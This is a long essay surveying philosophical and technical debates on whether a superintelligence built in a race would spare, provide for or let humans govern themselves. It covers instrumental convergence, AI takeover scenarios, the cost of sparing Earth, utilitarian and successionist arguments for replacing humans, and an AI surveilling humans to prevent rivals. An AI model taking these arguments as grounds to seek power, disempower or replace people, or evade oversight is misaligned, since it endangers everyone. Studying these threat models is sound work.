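# Would advanced AI built in a race preserve human interests?

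## What it would mean for AI to preserve human interests, and what it would cost

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what would happen to people if a company succeeded.

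That disagreement involves two questions. The first is whether a superintelligence would leave humans the resources they need to live and to govern themselves. A system with good values might do so as a matter of course. A system with only slight regard for people might do so because it would give up little, and a system with no regard for them might see no reason to. The second question is how a race affects developers. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the harm that its haste may cause, so it has a motive to cut its safety effort, meaning the time, staff and computing power it devotes, and the delay it accepts, to make a system safe instead of more capable. If less safety effort makes bad values more likely, then what the AI does for people depends partly on how hard its developers were racing.

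People fear that haste will produce misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what its developers intended in ways that matter once it is powerful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small case in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The definition includes "in ways that matter" because some unintended aims are harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

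In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against the will of humans. Ryan Greenblatt's definition, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs gained power from humans through deals that the AIs largely kept.

### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against assuming that an AI intelligent enough to run the world would also see that people matter. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for effective plans runs the same way whatever the plans are for, so a superb planner could care only about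 calculating the digits of pi.

A moral realist may object to the orthogonality thesis that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could still hold, because an agent might plan flawlessly but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, some as theoretical constructions and some as physically possible machines.

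Both are claims about which minds are possible, not about how likely a company training a real system is to end up with any one of them. The thesis means only that a superintelligence isn't guaranteed to value human welfare. Bostrom allowed that deliberate effort might produce one that does, though he thought one devoted to calculating pi was probably easier to build.

The case for worrying about an AI that is devoted to pi and has nothing against people rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Acquiring resources matters most here, because mature technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything an agent might want. Once an AI can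 build self-replicating space probes, it only needs to launch one to start collecting distant resources, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from distant stars to power better planning and stronger defences. One with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Humans might be a threat to such an agent, and in Bostrom's words "they certainly constitute physical resources".

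But he adds that expansion may be a waste of effort for an agent without technology that makes it easy, and he admits that nobody fully understands the strategic reasons an agent has when it faces rivals of similar strength.

Thorstad thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier step. He grants that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. A catastrophe would require an AI that gives far too little weight to what happens to people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs the rest. He finds no argument that training will produce misalignment on that scale, and notes that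 many of the stock examples involve very simple systems.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the older claim that power is a convergent goal. He models an agent that maximises expected utility and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Power is a convergent goal in this model, on several definitions of power. But many of the choices an agent could face can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals, and the result gives no predictions about those choices. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which includes the case that matters here, a superintelligence in a position to take over.

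The two philosophers can both be right. A randomly chosen goal favours seizing power when total power is available, but developers do not choose goals at random, and training might give a system moral constraints against seizing power. Whether it would is an empirical question, and Tarsney says he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

### Four outcomes

"Preserving human interests" can mean at least four things:

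1. Survival: the people alive when the superintelligence arrives go on living.
2. A reserved share: the superintelligence leaves humans some part of all available resources, or spends it on them.
3. Self-government: humans decide for themselves what happens within that share.
4. Control of the long-term future: humans decide what becomes of everything else, including the stars within reach.

An AI could easily preserve some of these interests without the others. People in a comfortable zoo would have survival and a reserved share but no say in anything. An AI might also let everyone now alive live out a natural life but allow no civilisation after them, which one reader commenting on the question did not count as killing. Even survival needs a definition. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI scans someone's brain and runs the copy on a computer against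 that person's will, or rewires someone to have wildly different preferences. He does not count it as death if the person consents to the upload. He treats anyone who survives a takeover as disempowered, meaning alive but unable to decide humanity's future.

Much confusion comes from conflating the four. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no regard for humans would destroy them. When pressed in the comments, he wrote that he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid, since this mattered little to him compared with the fate of the cosmos. Another commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who predicts that everyone will die should believe it on good evidence. That seems right. Predictions of extinction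 and of lost control need different support, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

Philosophers who ask whether a superintelligence with good values would set something aside for humans are discussing the reserved share and self-government. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that an AI built in haste would deprive people of all four, including survival. Greenblatt and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano think a little kindness might be enough for humans to survive and perhaps receive a small share, but neither finds that prospect acceptable, because the long-term future would still be lost. Those who rely on trade and law mainly expect humans to keep what they own and live on it. Formal models of races tend to have a single bad outcome, a disaster, which can stand for the loss of any of the four. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace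 humanity, concerns the long-term future and, in its blunter forms, survival too.

### What sparing humans would cost

Thorstad's scruples are strong enough to resist the large temptation of a bank vault. An AI that had already taken over would instead have to decide how much to give up to leave people alone. If it had to give up only a little, a much weaker scruple might be enough.

Start with sunlight. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with collectors to capture its whole output, and the question is what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius $d$ is Earth's distance from the Sun. That sphere has an area of $4\pi d^2$. Earth blocks a disc of area $\pi r^2$, where $r$ is its own radius. NASA's *Earth* (2009) gives 6,378 km for the radius and 149.60 million km for the mean distance, so the fraction is

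$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{6{,}378}{299{,}200{,}000}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping all of humanity alive takes roughly 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) also gives these figures, and argues that needing to give up only a little energy is not a reason to give it up.

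One star is a small part of what a superintelligence could eventually reach, though, and it would probably lose more from the delay involved in preserving humans. The fastest possible industrial growth on Earth would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans or stripping the biosphere for energy and material. An AI that wanted to avoid this would have to build more slowly at first. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, estimated that keeping physical humans alive would cause a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano, replying to Soares, also guessed "more like a month than a year", and added that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should think of the delay in hours or days.

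Delay reduces the resources we can reach, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away. Nothing sent from here today can ever reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and that radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so waiting a year loses about $3/(16.5\times10^{9})$, or $1.8\times10^{-10}$, of the reachable volume. Waiting a month loses about $1.5\times10^{-11}$, or one part in 66 billion.

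This is consistent with what the two researchers say. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would use well under a billionth of all the resources the AI systems will ever have, and Christiano puts the gain from killing humans at between a trillionth and a billionth. The length of the delay is a guess, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort, but the conclusion doesn't depend on his guess being accurate. By the same arithmetic, the delay would have to last about five and a half years, or sixty times his guess, to use up a billionth.

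The resources an AI would have to give up depend on what it preserves. By Greenblatt's ranking, keeping people only as uploads would take the least, which might be about a trillionth of resources or even less, equivalent to a delay of about two days. Keeping living humans in shelters while industry ruins the planet outside would take more. Keeping Earth itself intact would take the most, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth. An AI that devotes very few resources to human welfare might therefore preserve people but let the oceans boil.

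None of these estimates includes letting humans govern themselves. Soares argues that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would find it easier to remove the danger than to police it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the chance of serious trouble from humans negligible by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. That may well be enough to guard against humans, but guarding against them would presumably mean watching what people build and stopping them from building certain things. People living under those terms would survive and keep their reserved share, but they would not fully control their own affairs.

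A small fraction can still be a large amount. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, so a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, which is billions of stars. An AI that had any use for stars and didn't care about people at all would have a reason to hurry. Redwood Research notes that if an AI values resources now far more than resources later, a month's delay could lose it more than one part in a million of what it values.

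### The question as a sum

The price matters only in combination with the AI's values, and one can set the whole problem out as a sum over three cases. Let $G$ be the case where the superintelligence has good values, with human interests among its main aims. Let $K$ be slight kindness, a willingness to spend a tiny fraction of its resources, such as a billionth, on what weaker beings want. Let $I$ be indifference. Then

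$$P(\text{provided for}) = P(G)\,P(\text{provided for}\mid G)+P(K)\,P(\text{provided for}\mid K)+P(I)\,P(\text{provided for}\mid I).$$

Each product is the chance of a case times the chance that humans are provided for if that case occurs. "Provided for" has to refer to just one of the four outcomes in each calculation, because the chances will differ between outcomes. Slight kindness could make human survival likely but do almost nothing for human control of the long-term future. The calculation would need another term for an AI that actively wanted to kill or alter people. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely but possible.

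This breakdown shows where people disagree. Soares thinks $P(K)$ is small because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. Christiano thinks AI preferences will form messily and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Someone who expects trade and law to protect humans is making a claim about $P(\text{provided for}\mid I)$, and could accept everything Soares says about values.

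Before any superintelligence exists, a race between developers may reduce safety effort and so make good values less likely. It also helps decide whose aims the winning system serves. Afterwards, the AI systems themselves may compete, which changes how much they give up by sparing humans. A few days' delay would hardly matter to a single AI in full control, but if several AI systems were fighting over the same resources, it might decide which of them gets the most. Christiano considers this kind of competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with good values would face the same pressure, since any resources it used on people would be unavailable for holding off a rival with worse values.

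If AI systems are indifferent to humans, humans could fare well or badly. If no AI is close to absolute power, each may have reason to keep its bargains and follow common rules, which might give humans some protection. Or the AI systems might settle terms among themselves and, as another of Soares's readers suggested, leave humanity out of the negotiations.

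## Whether a superintelligence with good values would set resources aside for humans

A superintelligence with good values might not set resources aside for humans, because some serious moral theories give humans no special claim to them. The clearest example is total utilitarianism, in which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. If a total utilitarian AI could produce more well-being by building something other than people from the same matter, it would have a reason to do so with all the matter it could reach, including the Earth.

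In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds, which run on computers, could probably be super-beneficiaries, meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own well-being. They assume that a suitably designed digital mind could be conscious, and they list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. Some of these concern how few resources a digital mind needs. It needs no house or car and doesn't age or fall ill. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life.

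Other items on the list concern happiness. Hunger, boredom and habit limit human pleasures, and our pains are probably more intense than our pleasures because of how we evolved. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. An engineer might design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. The argument also applies if well-being consists in getting what one wants, since a designer could make minds whose desires are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

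*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's list runs together two claims. The first is that a single digital mind could be a "super-beneficiary", able to get more out of a resource than any human. The second is that digital minds could outweigh humans by sheer number, and the ease of copying software supports only this one. Someone who thinks we should compare claims one person at a time might give way to a single being with vastly more at stake, yet refuse to sacrifice a life so that a billion others could each gain a little. A total utilitarian can't refuse. Shulman and Bostrom themselves conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist we should give them everything and let humanity perish when it stops being useful.

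### An AI told to do what is right

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses giving an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. Programmers then wouldn't have to lock in their own moral mistakes permanently, but the true morality might be bad for us. If the AI discovered that an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, it might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, which Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, defined as matter organised in the best possible way for generating pleasure. We would probably all die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to generate pleasure.

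Bostrom also considered a milder instruction, to do what humanity would want on reflection so long as it is morally permissible. This would leave plenty of room for human wishes if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but almost none if only the best available act is permissible.

He himself preferred to let the AI have nearly everything and keep back a preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so the preserve would take up only one part in $10^{11}$. His count may be too high for the region that spacecraft could still reach, since the rate at which galaxies are moving out of reach implies a total nearer 17 billion. Even then, one galaxy would be less than a ten-billionth of the total.

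Bostrom said that choosing the preserve was consistent with placing great weight on morality. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) disagreed in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He argued that the choice affects only what happens inside the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere doesn't bear on whether it is right. Inside the Milky Way, the choice might mean $10^{24}$ thriving beings where there could have been $10^{45}$ even happier ones. He compared excusing this because the Milky Way is a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he didn't think it showed much respect for morality.

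Haggstrom's point seems right against a strict total utilitarian. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, the resources we could eventually reach are enough for at least $10^{58}$ human lives lived as uploads. One part in $10^{11}$ of that is still $10^{47}$ lives, and no loss is too small to count under a theory that simply adds up well-being.

*Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015) opened an online discussion of the passage, in which one commenter rejected the objection. He found it inhuman to begrudge people a single galaxy after they had filled the rest with good. He added that we might still be unsure about morality after the AI had thought about it, and that a finite gain might count for nothing if the universe were infinite. Another reader replied that this last argument would make every finite act pointless. The first commenter's best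 argument was that people are more likely to build an AI that benefits the universe if they expect to keep part of it. This gives the builders a reason to promise a preserve, but it is less clear that it gives a utilitarian AI a reason to keep the promise afterwards.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom turn this bargain into a choice between three policies:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value on the total utilitarian view | Value for ordinary human interests |
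|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | near zero | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | near zero |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% | 90% or more |

The near-zero entries are a simplification, but a reasonable one if digital minds are vastly more efficient than people and policy B means that people die. The utilitarian figure for C follows if well-being rises in proportion to resources. Giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources then loses a ten-thousandth of the value, or slightly less, because the humans who live on those resources are happy too.

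The human figure needs more support. Shulman and Bostrom rest it on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible and do not derive it, but a simple model gives something close. Suppose people value each tenfold increase in wealth equally, and let $W$ be all the resources there will ever be, as a multiple of what humanity has now. Then

$$\frac{\text{gain to humans from C}}{\text{gain to humans from A}}=\frac{\log_{10}W-4}{\log_{10}W}=1-\frac{4}{\log_{10}W}.$$

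Dividing $10^{58}$ possible lives by the roughly $10^{10}$ people alive today gives a $W$ of about $10^{48}$. With a ten-thousandth of all resources, humans would then get 92% of the gain they could have had from owning everything. Bostrom's single galaxy, out of his hundred billion, is ten million times smaller than that share, but in the same model it gives them 77%. Someone who thinks people could never find a use for more than one galaxy would put both figures near 100%.

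The result depends heavily on $W$ being enormous, since humans get 90% only if $W$ is at least $10^{40}$. If the AI could never leave the Earth, a ten-thousandth of the planet's surface would give eight billion people about 51,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Costa Rica. If it could use the Sun's whole output, a ten-thousandth would be over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So policy C is generous if the AI expands into space and leaves people somewhere to live while it does.

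Policy C is most attractive before anyone knows who will win. If A and B are equally likely, each side expects half of what it wants, whereas C gives the utilitarian 99.99% and the humans at least 90%, so both should take it. On these figures, the humans should prefer C unless they are more than 90% sure of getting A, and the utilitarian should prefer it unless it is more than 99.99% sure of getting B. But a superintelligence that has already taken over can have B for certain. If it cares only about the total sum of well-being, it then has reason to choose B over honouring the compromise.

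Shulman and Bostrom see this problem, and say that describing a good compromise is easier than making one last. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and that design their successors to want it too. It may be wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance, and we would worry about parents who edited a child's genes to fix the child's loyalties. They reply that a digital mind may have no natural default to leave alone, since a programmer has to choose some preferences, and that a light respect for older humans need not cause the mind any inner conflict. This seems a reasonable answer, but it also means that the reserved share would depend on the AI valuing something besides total well-being.

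### Claims that people already have

Many moral theories would support setting resources aside for humans. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontologists usually think it wrong to give somebody else's possessions to whoever would benefit most, though they admire people who give away their own. An AI that agreed would let people keep their homes and farms without having to work out how much happier a digital mind could be on the same land.

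But a right to keep what we have covers very little outside the Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people could claim more because a project that launches a superintelligence imposes a vast risk on everyone else. The compensation it owes them is so large that it could only take the form of a stake in the benefits. That would entitle people to a share of new wealth, even if they had nothing before.

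Ownership normally brings some self-government, because owners decide what to do with their property. Humans may not keep that control if digital minds also have rights. In Shulman and Bostrom's example of a basic income, if digital minds have an equal claim to it and can copy themselves quickly, the equal payment falls towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. If each digital mind has a vote, they soon form an enormous majority and control taxation and property law. Humans could then lose their share through proper democratic procedure, without anyone's rights being violated.

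One remedy is to ask what rules we would accept for ourselves. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, we would limit how many babies people made, or require parents to set aside money for each child's upkeep. If people could copy themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Equal treatment would then allow similar limits on digital minds. This approach deals well with someone who manufactures voters, but less well with billions of digital minds who already exist and have done nothing wrong. In their later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman warn that simply applying current human norms to beings so different from us would not always be appropriate.

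Other arguments for privileging humans are weaker. People might claim a share of resources because they hold power, but that is close to saying that might makes right, and it would give them no claim after an AI takeover. They might claim a share because they belong to the human species, but racial supremacists have argued the same way for their own groups. A more respectable argument is that we owe more to members of our own community, but AI systems that work with us as advisers and assistants might belong to that community more than distant strangers do.

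### What moral uncertainty adds

An AI that wasn't sure which moral theory was true might keep some resources for humans as a hedge, depending on how it handled the uncertainty. Suppose it gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and multiplies each theory's stakes by its probability. A ten-thousandth of the available resources could support $10^{54}$ lives, which count as $10^{53}$ after multiplying by 10%. That far outweighs anything at stake for ten billion humans, so the AI would give everything to digital minds even though it thinks total utilitarianism is probably false.

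Humans would probably fare better if a superintelligence that was unsure which moral theory is right gave each theory a share of the decision roughly in proportion to its probability. The method has to prevent the theory that assigns the largest values from always deciding the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty favours setting at least some resources aside for existing humans, even for someone who thinks the best use is probably elsewhere. This protection may still fade as a superintelligence gets better at moral philosophy and its doubts shrink. Hedging also justifies giving humans resources more readily than giving them control over those resources, because an AI could address its doubts about human welfare by keeping people comfortable.

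### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal avoids having programmers choose a moral theory. He suggested that an AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He wanted the AI to hold back where it can't predict those wishes with confidence or where people would still deeply disagree, and to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer the future towards one. Bostrom compares this to food. People have different favourite dishes, but they can all agree that dinner shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them.

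The process would run once and then replace itself with whatever the extrapolated wishes favoured. Bostrom suggests that people might want a paternalistic AI, a democratic world government, or an endowment for each person to use freely while respecting everyone else's. They might also want the AI to shut itself down.

The proposal gives humanity a say over all of the resources, and therefore over the long-term future, rather than a fixed share. But that say belongs to idealised versions of people, and because these versions will never exist, an AI has to predict what they would choose. People alive today cannot appeal if they dislike the answer. Wiser humans seem unlikely to vote for their own deaths, and the rule that favours objectors makes such a vote even harder to pass. They might well vote for something that most people now would find strange or unwelcome, though, and the proposal lets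 present people govern themselves only if their idealised selves would approve.

It also matters whose wishes count. Bostrom suggests that the AI might start with all living adult humans and let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. He worries that an ungenerous minority could then block protection for animals or digital minds. Carlsmith thinks the reasons for consulting all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, also apply to AIs that have moral status and already share the world with us. Leaving them out because their values differ from ours would set a bad precedent, since a team of programmers could use the same reason to leave out most humans. I see no easy way around this problem. If AIs are included, humans will have less say the more AIs people have created by then.

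### The argument for replacing humans

Each of these grounds assumes that humanity's survival has some value. In 2017 Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that we should bring our species to an end once we can create artificial beings with much better lives. He starts from the widely shared belief that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain of our own. People believe this even about choices, such as those on climate, that change which people will be born. Shiller says such choices can't harm or help particular future people in the usual sense, and can only bring about a better-off population or a worse-off one. He therefore sees no clear line between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better when we can do so with little sacrifice.

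He then assumes that we will be able to build artificial creatures that can fall in love, write novels and feel joy, without our ageing, cruelty or unfulfillable desires. Because land, energy and raw materials are limited and such creatures would make better use of them, he concludes that it would be good and decent to let them take our place.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacing humanity. Instead, people would have artificial children in place of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit them to refuse. An AI that acted within these limits would let everyone now alive survive, with enough to live on and the freedom to refuse, but humanity would eventually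 die out. A developer who favoured replacement could not use Shiller's argument to justify imposing it.

One objection is that human imperfection gives life depth, since an achievement means little without the risk of failure. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be imperfect too, which seems a sufficient answer. Nicholas Agar's argument, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss, is harder to dismiss. He holds that humans have their own reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would override ours. Shiller's principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, and people who care about their grandchildren or their culture may not consider the end of both a small sacrifice. Shiller finds this attachment to our species understandable but sees no weighty justification for it.

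How humans are replaced also matters. *unpicking extinction* separates a humanity that gradually changes into something else from one that its successors kill. The essay treats gradual change as harmless, noting that we already alter our bodies with transplants and implants, but points out that nobody would think their own murderer a worthy heir. Shiller also rules out force. Wanting artificial descendants doesn't require wanting to disappear, either. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. People could have that benefit and still have children.

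Shiller's argument is about how best to use the resources of one planet, and I think the strongest reply is that far more resources are available. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimising the rest of the accessible cosmos for whatever has most moral value. The Milky Way alone has between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ stars, so they think that reserving even the whole Solar System would barely reduce the resources left to optimise. They agree with Shiller that it is wrong to favour a species merely for being that species, but they argue that preserving what already exists has value, which they think could outweigh the gain from converting one more planet.

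Baum and Owe call the case for leaving the Earth to humans strong but not definitive. Someone who cares only about total happiness could repeat Haggstrom's objection, since one more planet of happier beings is still a gain. But Shiller asks for sacrifice only where it brings a great improvement, and for an AI that can fill billions of galaxies, taking the Earth as well would add proportionally almost nothing. Under Baum and Owe's plan, humans would keep the Earth but give up expanding beyond it.

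### A benevolent AI and the people it keeps

An AI could give people an ample share of resources and still want to improve them. In an essay about being "nicer than Clippy" (a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips), Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian has views about everyone's hobbies. If a man who spends his evenings drunk in front of bad television would get more pleasure from Mozart, a utilitarian would prefer that he listen to Mozart. Carlsmith calls a preference about what other people do within their own proper sphere "meddling". Anyone who ranks whole worlds by how good they are will tend to have such preferences, because what people do at home is part of the world being ranked.

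Shulman and Bostrom expect that advanced technology could shift the human balance of pleasure and pain, and they warn that radical changes might destroy someone's personal identity. An AI that aimed to satisfy people's preferences might need fewer resources to change those preferences than to satisfy them. It could set aside fourteen stars for humans and make them want nothing more. Under Greenblatt's definition, changing people this drastically against their will would count as killing them, even if they ended up happy.

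Bostrom notes that we might resent even a perfectly benevolent AI if it managed every detail of our lives, and might prefer one that intervened when things went catastrophically wrong and otherwise let us make our own mistakes.

Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that gives some weight to what others want because they want it. He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips with their own money. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but a liberal society leaves them alone. Most of what humans do might seem just as pointless to a superintelligence. If it had the tolerance Carlsmith describes, it would let people manage their share of resources even if it thought they did so badly, so they would have self-government as well as resources.

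In Carlsmith's story, the paperclip-makers then grow richer by lawful means until most of the resources of the future go into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from murder or theft. Respect for boundaries protects what people have, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the rest, or that the future will contain love or joy. He therefore thinks that some powerful agents must care about love and joy for their own sake.

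The boundaries have exceptions, too. A liberal society doesn't let parents torture their children at home, and Carlsmith would extend the ban to digital minds, which people may one day create and hurt on a personal computer. Shulman and Bostrom likewise want any compromise to prevent superhumanly bad lives, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. An AI with stricter views about suffering might go much further. One commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion observed that a civilisation devoted to noble struggle might contain more suffering than happiness, and that someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would object to it even in another galaxy. Enforcing even the narrow ban could require the AI to know what runs on every computer in the preserve. People would then have to accept some inspection of their private lives, even under the most tolerant AI Carlsmith has in mind.

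## The view that an AI built in haste would keep nothing for humans

Bostrom imagined a utilitarian AI that would destroy humanity for the sake of pleasure, which people at least recognise as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect worse from an AI built in haste. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, if built using "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped), would kill everyone and then use the stars for something of no value to anybody.

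The two answer hopeful readers in the book's long online supplement. Many of their answers rest on two points from *Resources for Chapter 5*: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. The first point explains why an indifferent AI would kill people. The second is harder to defend, and most of their dispute with other researchers is about it.

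### How an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI doesn't care about people at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI doesn't need to hate anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares repeats Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

One side effect is waste heat. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes an AI that covers the Earth's surface with data centres, power plants and factories, and scorches it with the heat they release. A planet sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If machines released as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, the planet's absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 19%, to shed the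 extra. As a rough estimate, that would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C. Christiano, who rejects much of Soares's case, thinks such industrial by-products are a more plausible cause of death than the loss of sunlight.

The loss of sunlight would probably come later. If an AI enclosed the Sun in collectors or took it apart for fuel, the Earth would freeze and everything on it would die, even if the AI never touched a living thing.

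An AI might also burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he did years ago and hasn't checked since, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. By that figure, all the life on Earth holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. This would be almost worthless to an AI that already had the whole Sun, but worth more at the start, when energy was scarce and the AI was in a hurry. If burning the biosphere brought expansion forward by ten days, the AI would reach about a twelfth of a galaxy that it would otherwise have lost. Soares adds that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, so long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

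The danger that survivors build a second superintelligence would matter far more to the AI than the resources needed to spare them. Suppose that sparing humanity takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the survivors build a rival which takes everything. The AI's expected loss to the rival is then a thousand times larger than the resources it would use to spare humanity. Watching people closely would reduce the risk, but Soares points out that the monitoring would have to work against people trying to evade it. Even if Christiano is right that guarding against humans would take very few resources, the AI would still need some reason to want them alive.

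### Seventy-seven dollars

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big* by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. Taking the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as the Earth receives of the Sun's output gives

$$4.54\times10^{-10}\times\$170{,}000{,}000{,}000\approx\$77.18.$$

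Arnault would never notice losing $77, but he will not send it to a stranger who asks. Likewise, an AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth has slightly less energy for its other goals, and it has no reason to accept that loss unless it values something on Earth.

Yudkowsky says the comparison is narrow. He isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good, and Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted it. Giving money away at random wouldn't help either. His fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

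This defeats the argument from size. Anyone who expects the AI to spare the Earth has to explain why it would want to, and once they have a good explanation, the size of the Solar System matters much less. But the comparison is not evidence that an AI would lack the motive, and Christiano thinks it may well have one.

The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it can get. An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no use for the rest. Yudkowsky answers that developers would not stop at an AI like that. If OpenAI's system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen other companies would carry on. So competition may affect how carefully developers work and also lead them to discard systems that would be satisfied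 with little.

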